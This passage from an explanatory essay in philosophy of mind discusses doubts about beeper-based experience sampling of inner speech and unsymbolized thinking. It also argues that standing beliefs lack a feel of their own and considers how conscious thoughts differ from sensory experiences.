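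More recent arguments have been about whether the method can measure accurately. Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues, in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics*, found that questionnaires gave frequencies for inner experiences two to four times as high as the beeper did, and blamed the questionnaires. Brinthaupt, Morin and Uttl (2024), in *Comparing incomparables*, replied that the two methods measure different things. One of the questionnaires asked how often people talk to themselves in particular situations. We would not expect the answer to match how often they do so at random moments, just as people don't carry umbrellas as often on an average day as on a rainy one.

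Brinthaupt and colleagues also object to the beeper method. Participants may have to remember a moment of experience for up to 24 hours, and the interviewers then guide, write up and revise what they say. The samples are very small. With 12 participants, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.57 to 0.57. The newer results also differ from those of 2008. People also tend to leave out whatever seems irrelevant. In one experiment, people who had watched videos of car accidents rarely mentioned that the road was dry, but when asked whether it was wet or dry, they were almost always right.

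Some of these doubts affect unsymbolized thinking less than others do. Evelyn's interviewer asked whether there were words or pictures, so Evelyn could have mentioned them. But a question can suggest an answer, and Hurlburt and Akhter accept that they can't be sure their interviewers never led anyone. They call for studies by independent researchers. For now, the figure of 22 per cent is best treated as a rough estimate for one group of students. The philosophical question depends less on the exact figure, since a single clear case of a felt thought without words, images or emotions would refute Tye.

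### Beliefs that last through the night

None of this shows that beliefs in general have a feel. The walker keeps her belief about the sky during dreamless sleep, when there is nothing it is like to be her. Strawson, Pitt, and Horgan and Tienson can all agree, because their claims are about conscious episodes of thinking. If they are right, her belief may have a feel whenever she thinks about the sky, but that feel can't be part of what it is to believe something, because the belief continues without it.

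The dispute over whether thoughts have a feel of their own affects how we should contrast an experience with a conscious thought. If they don't, seeing a red sky differs from thinking that the sky is red partly because only seeing has a quality in its own right. If they do, both have phenomenal character, and the difference must lie in what each is like. As Tye notes, some writers use "qualia" only for the qualities of sensory experience, so for them thoughts have no qualia by definition. But that would only settle what to call the feel of a thought. When the blind neighbour thinks about the red sky, there may well be something it is like for her to think it, but the sky still doesn't look red to her.
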